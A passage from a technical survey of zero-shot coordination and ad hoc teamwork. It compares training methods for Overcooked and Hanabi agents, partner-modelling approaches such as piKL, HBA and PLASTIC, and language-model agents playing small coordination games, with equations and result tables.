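Jha and colleagues built a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable Overcooked kitchens and trained CEC agents on these kitchens, excluding the five standard layouts. CEC agents still had higher average cross-play scores on those five than FCP and self-play agents that had trained on them. The agents were also tested on 100 new kitchens. CEC agents could still cook in these, but FCP scored zero in all of them, as did E3T, a self-play method that mixes random actions into the partner's play and trains the agent to predict the partner's actions. Training CEC agents for another 100 million steps on one standard layout improved their cross-play on it but made them worse in new kitchens.

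In a study with 80 people, half played in the Counter Circuit layout and half in Coordination Ring. CEC agents scored significantly higher than FCP agents but lower than E3T agents, although FCP and E3T had trained on the layout being tested and CEC had not. Participants rated CEC as more adaptive and more enjoyable to play with than E3T, and CEC had the fewest collisions. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC learns general norms, such as getting out of the way, and that following them can lower the score when the person plays badly.

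The agents may also have benefited from encountering so many different positions, as in the experiment with varied starts. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so these tests do not show whether varied tasks help strangers exchange private information.

### Blocked states

State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), from May 2026, creates variety without a generator for new tasks. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, train partners in the original game but subtract a penalty when they enter certain states:

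$$\tilde{R}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) - \alpha\, \mathbb{1}[s_{t+1} \in \tilde{S}].$$

Each set of blocked states $\tilde{S}$ pushes the partners towards a different way of doing the task. In practice, they receive a larger penalty as they approach a blocked state. One network learns to act as all these partners and receives the blocked states as an input. The main agent doesn't receive them and trains on the normal reward, partly with copies of itself and partly with these partners. Blocking an essential state, such as the one where a cook picks up a dish, would produce useless partners, so the program gradually samples such states less often.

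In a game where four agents must each reach a different one of four goals, there are $4! = 24$ ways to assign the goals, so self-play agents can clash in many ways. SBC scored 957 in cross-play, almost as high as its 982 in self-play. The next best method in cross-play was FCP, at 236. Kang and colleagues also compared cross-play scores in Overcooked, using ten seeds per method.

| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
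|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO (self-play) | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| E3T | 38 | 98 | 165 | 105 |
| CEC | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| FCP | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| SBC | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

FCP averages 160 over these layouts and CEC 132, whereas Jha and colleagues found CEC ahead. One difference is that Jha and colleagues trained every method for three billion steps, while Kang and colleagues trained FCP for 30 million. Results for plain self-play also vary between studies. In Forced Coordination, Gessler and colleagues and Kang and colleagues reported almost the same self-play score (199 and 200), but their cross-play scores were 138 and 10. SBC's lead is large, though Kang and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each environment.

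In their study with 40 people, SBC had the highest score on all five layouts, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth cooperation.

### Larger populations in one network

Training a separate network for each partner limits the size of a population. Scalable Population Training (ScaPT), which Hui, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, puts the whole population into one network. The partners share most of it, and each has only a small output module of its own. To keep the modules from becoming identical, ScaPT aims to raise the mutual information between the action $a$ and the module $u$ that chose it, given the history $h$:

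$$I(A; U \mid H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(a \mid u, h)}{p(a \mid h)}\right].$$

This is zero if all modules act alike. In practice, when one module chooses an action, training lowers the value that the other modules give to that action. Without this term, the modules soon chose the same action almost every time.

In five-player Hanabi, ScaPT averaged 11.07 in cross-play, compared with 4.17 for TrajeDi and 5.13 for MEP, a method that rewards a population for varied actions. But the memory limit meant that TrajeDi and MEP could train only one partner each. In the two-player game, Hui and colleagues ran all three methods with the shared network and five partners. ScaPT scored 20.77, MEP 20.09 and TrajeDi 15.95, and the difference between ScaPT and MEP is within the statistical error.

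A larger population also did not always help. In the five-player game, ScaPT's cross-play score rose from 7.88 with two partners to 11.07 with five, then fell to 8.40 with 15.

### How test partners decide the ranking

Off-belief learning had the highest cross-play score, 23.80, in the same two-player comparison, but averaged 3.80 with 40 agents from ordinary self-play methods. ScaPT averaged 15.95 with those agents, so the choice of test partners can reverse a ranking.

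ZSC-Eval is a set of tools for choosing test partners more systematically. Wang and colleagues first train many candidate partners, each with an extra reward or penalty for certain events, such as picking up a particular ingredient. They also train a best response to each candidate. They then select candidates whose best responses differ as much as possible, because partners that look different may all call for the same behaviour from a teammate. The test set consists of the selected partners and less skilled copies of them.

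The agent's score with each partner is a ratio,

$$\frac{J(\pi, \pi_k)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi_k), \pi_k)},$$

which compares it with an agent trained specially for that partner. A score of 54 with a partner that could reach at most 60 gives 0.9, while a score of 100 out of a possible 200 gives 0.5. The final result averages the middle half of these ratios.

The next table shows how five methods ranked in Counter Circuit with different test partners. HSP adds partners with hidden preferences, like the cook who wants tomato soup, to the population. COLE trains with a population that keeps evolving.

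| Test partners | HSP | FCP | MEP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – |
| ZSC-Eval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Network imitating people | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

With self-play agents as test partners, COLE comes first and HSP fourth, the reverse of their order with people. In Coordination Ring, the rankings from ZSC-Eval and the imitation network matched the human ranking equally well (0.90), so the evidence for ZSC-Eval's advantage comes from one layout and five methods. ZSC-Eval's test partners may also favour HSP, which trains with similar partners. In Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval ranked HSP second, while the human ranking placed it third.

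Measured by these ratios, the methods fell further short of the best possible result with skilled partners than with moderately skilled ones, a weakness that average scores can hide. Larger populations also helped less with skilled partners. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training populations contain too few experts who play in different ways.

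## Modelling the partner from past records and from play

A population of simulated partners is a guess about whom an agent will meet. Sometimes the agent has better evidence, since future partners may have left records of earlier games, and any partner's actions during play reveal something about its policy. An agent can use both sources to estimate its partner's policy when the two have no prior agreement.

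### Imitation and its best response

The most direct way to use records is to train a network to predict what people did. Given recorded histories $\tau^i$ and the actions $a$ that followed them, this method, known as behavioural cloning, looks for the policy $\pi_h$ that maximises

$$\sum \log \pi_h(a \mid \tau^i).$$

Designers can then use this human model as a fixed partner in the simulator and train a best response to it, as Carroll and colleagues did in Overcooked. If the model perfectly matched the people the agent will meet, no other agent could do better with them on average.

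In practice the model can be far from perfect. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, trained one on about 236,000 two-player Hanabi games from the website Board Game Arena, in which the players averaged 15.88 points. It correctly predicted 63.6% of the moves in games not used for training. Two copies of the model playing together averaged 19.72 points when they always took the most probable action, which filters out many of the players' occasional mistakes. When they drew actions at random with the predicted probabilities, which is closer to how a varied group of people plays, they averaged only 8.81.

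A best response to the model adds another problem, because it is trained on the model's errors too. Suppose that in every recorded game of Cat and Dog, Alice removed the wall. The model learns that Bob names an animal he can see. The records contain no example of Bob seeing only a light, but the network still produces an answer, which might be "cat" for a lit bulb and "dog" for a dark one. An Alice trained with this model would use the light and earn 10 in training. A real Bob would probably pass, and the pair would earn 0.5 instead of the 5 they could have earned by removing the wall.

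In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) suspect that their best response to a human model in Hanabi learned to exploit the model, because it averaged 23.19 with the model, which averages 19.72 with a copy of itself. They also warn that unfamiliar moves can make people abandon their usual way of playing, or even quit because their partner seems to make no sense.

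### Search with a penalty for unusual moves

Jacob and colleagues address this with piKL, a search method that looks for better actions but charges a price for moving away from the human model. At each decision, it chooses the action probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(\tau^i, a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_h), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_h) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_h(a \mid \tau^i)}.$$

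The first term is the expected return according to the search. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if $\pi$ equals the human model and grows as $\pi$ favours actions that people rarely take. The solution is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_h(a \mid \tau^i)\, e^{Q(\tau^i, a)/\lambda}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all actions. To check this, one can rewrite the objective as $\lambda \log Z - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. This is the update that Sokota and colleagues use for small changes to a blueprint, with $\eta = 1/\lambda$ and the human model as the blueprint.

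The penalty weight $\lambda$ is measured in points. If one action is worth $\lambda$ points more than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. With a very large $\lambda$, the program simply imitates people, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero, it takes the action the search rates highest.

In the Cat and Dog example, suppose that after seeing a cat, the human model removes the wall with probability 0.98 and switches on the light with probability 0.01. The faulty model of Bob makes switching on the light look 5 points better than removing the wall. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the program favours the light by about 225 to 1. With $\lambda = 2$, it favours removing the wall by about 8 to 1. But the penalty cannot distinguish an error in the model of Bob from a real improvement, so it would also block a real improvement of the same size.

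In chess and Go, searching with a human model predicted people's moves slightly better than the model alone and won most games against it. For Hanabi, Jacob and colleagues used the human model as the blueprint for SPARTA. They used a learned belief network because people often make moves that the model would not. The table shows how often this program, piKL-SPARTA, predicted the human move. It also shows the program's average score with a partner that only imitates people, and its average score when both players search independently. All players take their most probable action.

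| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Human moves predicted | One player searches | Both search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain search) | 25.3% | 22.78 | 19.98 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.07 | 23.72 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.76 | 23.39 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 22.41 | 22.93 |
| 10 | slightly above 63.6% | 21.45 | 21.98 |
| No search | 63.6% | 19.72 | 19.72 |

With $\lambda = 10$, the program gains about two points and predicts people at least as well as before. Most of the improvement comes from avoiding disastrous moves. A move that uses up the last life loses so many points that it becomes unlikely even under a heavy penalty, but the program still follows human habits when the differences in value are smaller.

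The last column is also relevant to the problem of two agents searching without a shared seed. With no penalty, adding a second searcher lowers the score by almost three points, because each player misreads the other's deviations from the human model. With any of the penalties in the table, adding a second searcher raises the score, because both players stay close enough to the human model for their beliefs to remain roughly right.

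### Playing with people

Hu and colleagues built their 2022 agent, piKL3, in three steps. The first two use the human model as an anchor.

1. They generated 250,000 games with piKL, using penalties centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10 to represent players of different strength, and trained a new imitation network on them. This took 500 graphics processors 42 hours. The network receives the penalty as an input, so it can play at several levels, with self-play scores from 21.81 to 22.66.
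2. They trained a best response to this stronger human model. In the Q-learning target, the next action is the one that maximises $Q(\tau^i, a) + \lambda \log \pi_h(a \mid \tau^i)$, with $\lambda = 0.1$. This small penalty mainly decides between actions of nearly equal value.
3. During play, the agent searches with $\lambda = 2$, using its best response as the anchor, to catch serious errors in situations that training did not cover.

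In the first experiment, 56 volunteers each played one game with piKL3, one with a plain best response to imitation, and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The players could not chat and did not know who their partner was. The programs varied their thinking time so that it would not reveal which partners were programs. A game scored zero if the team lost its third life.

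| Volunteer's own description | With an expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (17 people) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Expert (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| All, including two newcomers | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

Hu and colleagues report that both programs outperformed the experts. The averages support this only weakly, because their standard errors are between 1.27 and 1.47, and the two programs did not differ significantly. The difference within the first column is much larger, with experts scoring 23.14 with each other and 9.12 with beginners, even though their own skill was the same. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts know a few standard sets of conventions and can quickly recognise which one a fellow expert follows.

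In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two programs for up to 20 games. With piKL3 they averaged 22.23 and reached a perfect score in 32% of games, compared with 21.21 and 23% with the plain best response. Neither difference is significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.097 for the average and p = 0.058 for perfect scores). Hu and colleagues could not run enough games to test the three steps separately, so it is unclear which of them helps.

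### When there are few records

Both studies needed hundreds of thousands of games. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which Dizdarević and colleagues set up in 2025, tests what designers can do with far fewer. It provides 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games from people who use a well-known system of conventions. The test partners are the stand-ins for people described earlier, which were trained on about 148,000 games that remain private and which run on the organisers' server. Entrants register beforehand and get a single run of 1,000 games, which makes it hard to tune an agent to these partners.

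Imitation alone was not enough to train the stand-ins either. When networks trained only to imitate people played with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of two-player games and 66% to 76% of three-player games. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reduced these rates to at most 0.34%. The resulting networks still predicted human moves almost as well as the imitation-only networks, and they gave hints about as often as people do.

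The table shows the average scores with these partners as of June 2025.

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to imitation | public | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | public | 12.76 | 14.03 |
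| Imitation alone | public | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to imitation, for comparison | all | 22.59 | 18.80 |

A language model, DeepSeek-R1, had the highest three-player score at 14.62, but over only 100 games. The last row of the table shows that the amount of data matters a lot. With all the records, the best response to imitation gains three points in the two-player game, enough to overtake off-belief learning, and seven in the three-player game.

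The challenge also scores how well each agent predicts people's moves, and this ranking has little in common with the ranking by play. Among the entrants, the agent trained only by imitation made the best predictions (a cross-entropy of 0.86 in the two-player test) but was the worst partner. The agent trained as a best response to imitation predicted very badly (10.82) but came second in play. An agent doesn't have to move like a person to be a good partner for one, and a network that usually predicts the right move can still lose the game through an occasional wrong move.

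### Inferring the partner's type during play

Records describe a group of players, but the agent has to play with one of them. In type-based ad hoc teamwork, the agent carries a library of types $\theta$, each a complete policy that the partner might be following. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) uses Harsanyi–Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA) as the general form of the method. The agent starts with a prior probability $P(\theta)$ for each type and updates it after every action the partner takes. After a history $H^t$ of $t$ actions,

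$$P(\theta \mid H^t) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_k \mid H^k, \theta),$$

where $\pi(a_k \mid H^k, \theta)$ is the probability that a partner of type $\theta$ would take the action $a_k$ that the agent saw. The agent then plays a best response to the mixture:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid H^t)\, Q_\theta(H^t, a),$$

where $Q_\theta$ is the expected return of an action with a partner of type $\theta$. With several partners, HBA usually treats their types as independent and updates each one separately.

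Suppose Bob plays Cat and Dog repeatedly with the same Alice and learns after each game which animal it was. His library has two types. The first switches the light on for a cat and off for a dog, and the second does the reverse. Each makes a mistake 10% of the time. Bob gives each type a probability of one half.

In the first game the light goes on. Under this mixture a cat and a dog are equally likely, so Bob passes for 0.5. The animal turns out to be a cat. The first type would have switched the light on with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, so

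$$P(\theta_1 \mid \text{on, cat}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

If the light goes on again in the second game, the probability of a cat is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Guessing "cat" is now worth $20 \times 0.82 - 10 = 6.4$, so Bob guesses. If he is right, the probability of the first type rises to 0.988, and his next guess is worth about 7.8.

Bob learns this quickly because he finds out what Alice knew when she acted. If he never saw the animal, he would have to average over both possibilities. Each type switches the light on half the time overall, so he could never learn her type from the light alone.

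### When the library is wrong

The update can mislead Bob if the library doesn't include his partner's true type. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019) assumes that the true type is always included, which designers can ensure in an experiment but not with strangers. Suppose neither type in the library describes Alice, because she flips the switch at random. Each game then supports one type or the other by chance and multiplies that type's odds by nine. After 100 games, one type will typically be ahead by about eight games, so Bob will give it odds of 43 million to one. He will keep guessing, which earns 0 on average, when passing would earn 0.5.

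With a library of deterministic types, a single mistake by the partner can rule out every type and leave the agent with no belief about which type it faces. Types also hide differences between individuals. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) points out that most methods train one best response per type without considering how individuals within that type vary.

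An early account of HBA, *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015), relies on an expert to write the types by hand. It proposes extensions that would let the agent learn new types during play and notice when a partner changes type.

The benefit of a correct partner model depends on the game and the planner. In *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents*, Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues (2017) gave a Hanabi search program models of its partners, and it played significantly better than the same kind of search without them. They left out the program with the hat-puzzle code, because simulating a partner that uses it would require the searcher to know its own cards. They also describe earlier work on a pursuit game, in which a planning agent did badly when its models did not match its teammates.

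### PLASTIC

PLASTIC (Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation) builds the library from the agent's own experience. It has two forms.

- PLASTIC-Model learns a model of each past team's behaviour and plans against the mixture of models.
- PLASTIC-Policy learns a policy for cooperating with each past team. With a new team, it works out which past team the newcomers most resemble and reuses that policy. This avoids planning, which is impractical in complicated settings such as robot football.

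PLASTIC also updates its beliefs more gently than Bayes' rule does. If a model assigned probability $L$ to the observed action, its weight is multiplied by $1 - \eta(1 - L)$. With $\eta = 0.5$, Bob's first observation would multiply the weights of his two types by 0.95 and 0.55, which raises the first type to 63% instead of the 90% given by Bayes' rule. A model that assigned the action zero probability would keep half its weight. The agent therefore takes longer to identify a partner that fits the library, but recovers more easily when the partner doesn't fit.

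In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2016) tested PLASTIC with more than 40 unknown teams on one task and seven on another. Independent developers had written the teammates without trying to make them similar, but PLASTIC still found similarities between past and current teammates and adapted quickly. In *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates*, Barrett and Stone (2015) used the policy version of PLASTIC in simulated robot football, where attackers try to score in one half of the pitch.

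These tests are a stronger check than most cross-play experiments, because the partners came from different people as well as different seeds. But they show only that new teams resembled old ones in these two tasks. If a new team resembles none of the old ones, PLASTIC has nothing suitable to reuse.

### Changing teams and several controlled agents

HBA and PLASTIC are easiest to apply when team membership is fixed. In open ad hoc teamwork, teammates can join or leave during the task. An ordinary neural network takes an input of fixed size, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size.

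Graph-based policy learning, a method from 2021, represents the team as a graph with one node per member. A recurrent network summarises what each teammate has done so far, which serves as an estimate of its type. When someone joins, the agent adds a node with an empty memory, and when someone leaves, it deletes that node. A second network predicts each teammate's next action. The third part estimates the value of a joint action from individual and pairwise terms:

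$$Q(s, a) = \sum_j Q_j(a^j) + \sum_{j<k} Q_{jk}(a^j, a^k).$$

The agent averages the formula's value over its predictions of the others' actions and picks its own best action. For five agents with six actions each, the formula needs 390 numbers (30 for individuals and 360 for pairs) instead of one for each of the 7,776 joint actions. The same networks produce the terms for every member, so a larger team needs no new parameters. However, the formula cannot represent an effect that appears only when three or more agents act together.

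Designers may control several members of a team but not all of them, as when a firm sends three robots to join two from elsewhere. Researchers posed this problem in 2024 as N-agent ad hoc teamwork, in which the designer controls $N$ agents in a team of $M$. With $N = 1$ this is ordinary ad hoc teamwork, and with $N = M$ the designer controls the whole team. The firm's three robots can agree on conventions with each other in advance, but they still have to adapt to the other two. If each of the three treated all four of its teammates as strangers, it could not benefit from such conventions.

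Policy optimisation with agent modelling was proposed for this problem and trains the controlled agents together. Each agent has a network that compresses its own observations into a description of its teammates. During training, the description is checked by using it to predict what those teammates see and do. At test time the agents need only the description, so they can run separately.

### Choosing among specialists

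Designers can find types in a simulated population instead of writing or recording them. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that a single best response to a large population tends to be a compromise that works tolerably with everyone and hardly adapts. They divide the population into groups and train a specialist for each. Theory of mind, a term from psychology, is the ability to reason about what others believe and intend.

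The groups come from cross-play scores. The similarity of teams $A$ and $B$ is their cross-play score divided by the average of their self-play scores:

$$s(A, B) = \frac{\mathrm{XP}(\pi_A, \pi_B)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_A) + J(\pi_B)\right]}.$$

In Cat and Dog, the similarity between two teams is 1 if they use the same light code and −1 if they use opposite codes. An algorithm then groups teams that are highly similar to one another.

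To match a new partner to a group, the agent uses networks that predict the partner's next intention, such as picking up an onion or serving a dish. One network is trained on all partners, and each group also has its own. The agent chooses the group whose network's predictions have so far been closest to the general network's, and hands control to that group's specialist. At the start of a game, the agent has not yet seen the partner act, so it picks a specialist at random.

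Ni and colleagues first tested the method in a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob guesses the number, then learns the answer. The players can use any of 24 one-to-one codes. As the training population grew, the single best response fell behind the specialists. In Overcooked, the method at least matched the single best response in six of seven kitchens when both cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they could not.

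The result didn't depend much on the number of groups or on how finely the designers defined the intentions. But the designers still had to write the list of intentions, and the test partners were simulated agents trained similarly to those in the training population.

### Leaving the adaptation to a sequence model

In-context reinforcement learning relies on the network itself to adapt, more than the other methods do. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, receives the history of its own recent games and must improve using only that history, with its parameters fixed. Algorithm Distillation trains the transformer on records of agents improving from random to expert play, so that it learns to continue the improvement. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict the best action from a sample of experience. Both have done well in single-agent tasks.

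Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested whether in-context reinforcement learning can adapt to partners in OvercookedV2. They recorded agents learning to cooperate with 80 partners and kept about 150 million time steps after filtering. The training partners came from reinforcement learning, while the test partners followed four kinds of handwritten rules. One of the methods they tested, AMAGO, trains on the same data to maximise the return instead of imitating actions.

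| Average return | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | AMAGO | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The agents did not improve over 100 episodes with the same partner. Larger networks, longer histories and direct information about the partner's actions made little consistent difference. In one kitchen, both transformers lost points on average while random actions scored zero, so the transformers were hindering their partners.

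The choice of test partners may partly explain the poor results. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the most capable kind of partner earned between 35 and 40 points even when the other cook acted at random, and exactly 40 with the trained agents. The two least capable kinds earned nothing with the trained agents. This leaves little room for good adaptation to raise the average. The choice of partners does not explain the losses in the harder kitchen, or why the agents' play stayed flat there too.

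### When to lead and when to follow

All these methods identify the partner and then adapt to it. If the partner can change its behaviour, the agent can instead steer it towards a better way of playing. The first version of *ConventionPlay* compares this to two strangers who each speak several languages and may try a few before settling on one. An agent that always adopts its partner's first choice could end up speaking the language they both know worst.

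An agent has to probe to find out what its partner can do, and probing means giving up some reward. Suppose two players have 20 rounds left and earn 1 per round with their current convention, but could earn 2 with a better one. One player tries the better convention for three rounds, during which they earn nothing. The partner then either switches or proves unable to, in which case they return to the old convention. If the partner can switch with probability $p$, the expected total is $34p + 17(1-p)$, which exceeds 20 when $p$ is above about 18%. With only five rounds left, the attempt isn't worth making even if the partner is certain to switch.

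HBA, as *E-HBA* (2019) describes it, makes only part of this calculation. When it looks ahead, it keeps the probabilities of the partner's possible types at their current values, so its estimate of an action's value leaves out the benefit of what the action would reveal about the partner.

Partners that adapt create a second difficulty. If both agents have learned to follow, each waits for the other to commit. *ConventionPlay* tested this in Task-Relay, a game in which two agents build an object with a choice of tools and must settle on one of five ways to do it. When all five were equally good, agents trained by synchronous k-level reasoning earned 88 on a normalised scale with partners that stuck to one way, but 9 with partners that could adapt to several, because neither side would start.

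*ConventionPlay* trains an agent to handle both kinds of partner in three stages.

1. It trains a population by self-play and uses cross-play scores to sort the members into conventions. Each member knows only one.
2. It trains a set of followers. Each is a best response to a few of the conventions, so it can adapt within that subset but not beyond it.
3. It trains the final agent with both groups. The agent isn't told which kind of partner it has, so it has to find out what the partner can do.

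The October 2026 version of *ConventionPlay* tested this in three games whose conventions all had different values. In the matching game, players choose an action 20 times and earn a reward when they match. In the meeting game, they must meet at one of six landmarks. The scores are normalised returns.

| Game | Partner | Fictitious Co-Play | Synchronous k-level, five levels | *ConventionPlay* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
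| Matching | fixed | 37.4 | 37.2 | 36.6 |
| Matching | adaptive | 24.0 | 25.7 | 52.6 |
| Meeting | fixed | 56.5 | 54.3 | 60.6 |
| Meeting | adaptive | 53.7 | 53.1 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | fixed | 38.9 | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| Task-Relay | adaptive | 14.5 | 3.3 | 53.7 |

When a fixed partner used the worst convention in the matching game, the *ConventionPlay* agent kept trying for a better one for three to six rounds, while most other agents adopted the partner's convention within three. *ConventionPlay* reports that this persistence reduced performance by no more than 5% with fixed partners, but in a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions differed in value, the agent scored 74.3 and the best alternative scored 81.3.

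The test partners in these experiments either held to one convention or were willing to follow. Two agents that both try to lead could fail to coordinate because each waits for the other to switch. If they disagree about which convention is best, they need a rule for who gives way, and neither can learn that rule from the other's moves if both keep insisting.

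## Coordination among language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far learned each game by playing it many times. An agent built on a large language model can join a game after reading a description of the rules. Nobody has trained it on that game with its partner, which may run on a model from another company. But both models have learned from large amounts of human writing, and the description names everything in the game. Other-Play treats "cat" and "dog" as interchangeable labels, while a language model has associations with the words and can put them in alphabetical order. If both models have the same associations, the agents could use them to coordinate without a prior agreement.

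### Choosing moves or writing a program

Hayler and colleagues tested two ways of using a language model as a player. A text agent receives the rules, its role and everything it has seen so far, and replies with its next move. A code agent receives only the rules and writes a joint policy as a Python program, with one function for each player. Writing a program is equivalent to a training run, so cross-play combines functions from two programs. A text agent is slower because it calls the model for every move, and its policy is harder to inspect.

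Both kinds of agent were told how cross-play works and asked to aim for a high score in it. Any failures therefore occurred even though the agents had been told their partners would be strangers.

### Opposite codes that both seem natural

In Cat and Dog, strangers should remove the wall and earn 5. As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro instead always used the code "lit means cat", which works when its partner is another Gemini 3 Pro. It reasoned that nothing favoured either code, then settled on this one as the usual choice. As Bob, GPT-5.2 reasoned that the "natural" reading was "dog" because a light is a kind of warning, and it did not consider passing.

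Hayler and colleagues also put each model in the same position 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched the light on for both animals, so the signal carried no information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the best strategy for strangers in both roles. But even their choices depended on the wording. Qwen3-14B ended the game more often when the rules were in German, although the payoffs were the same.

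Hayler and colleagues tested whether a model coordinates well with a copy of itself by telling each agent that its partner was an identical instance. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of cases and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. With such a partner, Bob can do no better than pass for 0.5. Knowing that the partner is a copy helps only if the model chooses the same code every time and in both roles.

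Copies of a model do better when they have to make the same choice than when they have to make different ones. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in one-move games, with each model told that its partner was the same model. A score of 0 matched the worst symmetric equilibrium and a score of 1 the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna came close to 1 in several kinds of game. But when the players had to choose different actions, Gemma 3 12B and two smaller Gemma models scored below −0.5, because two copies that reason alike tend to pick the same action.

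More reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. In Cat and Dog, GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 at low reasoning effort but 0.86 at high effort, because it more often imagined a shared convention when it reasoned for longer. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but removed it in 74% of cases at high effort, and Grok 4.5 went from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 11%, far below the older GPT-5.2.

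### Nine small games

Cat and Dog was one of nine games in the study. The others were as follows.

- Ad-Hoc Conventions repeats the signalling problem for ten rounds, so that players can form a code as they go. Showing the answer every time earns 50, and perfect signalling earns 100.
- A harder version hides which signal each of Alice's buttons produces.
- In Tiny Hanabi, the first player's action can reveal its card. The best return is 10, and a safe choice earns 8.
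- Tiny Hanabi Fixed changes the payoffs so that two opposite codes are equally good.
- In Brittle Bridge, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn.
- In Narrow Tunnel, two players must swap ends through a gap that holds only one of them.
- In the Matrix Game, one player picks a row and the other a column of a payoff table.
- In Permuted Levers, players try to match levers over ten rounds, but each sees the levers numbered differently.

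The code agents used Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The table shows returns averaged over the five models.

| Game | Both functions from one program | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, hidden buttons | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
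| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Brittle Bridge | −184.6 | −86.3 | −146.9 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |
| Matrix Game | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Permuted Levers | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

In Cat and Dog and Ad-Hoc Conventions, paired programs written by different models earned much less than the safe strategy would have. In Brittle Bridge, some programs failed even when paired with a partner program written by the same model, so the low scores there also reflect poor planning.

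Two programs for Narrow Tunnel show how reasonable rules can clash. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that the player heading right should wait, while GPT-5.2 wrote that this player should go first. If each player follows a different program, they either both wait or both try to enter from opposite ends, depending on who takes which side, and neither gets through.

Because of the cost, Hayler and colleagues tested only two models, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, as text agents on all nine games, pairing each model with itself. Both had high failure rates in every game except Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers.

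### Unfamiliar partners in Hanabi

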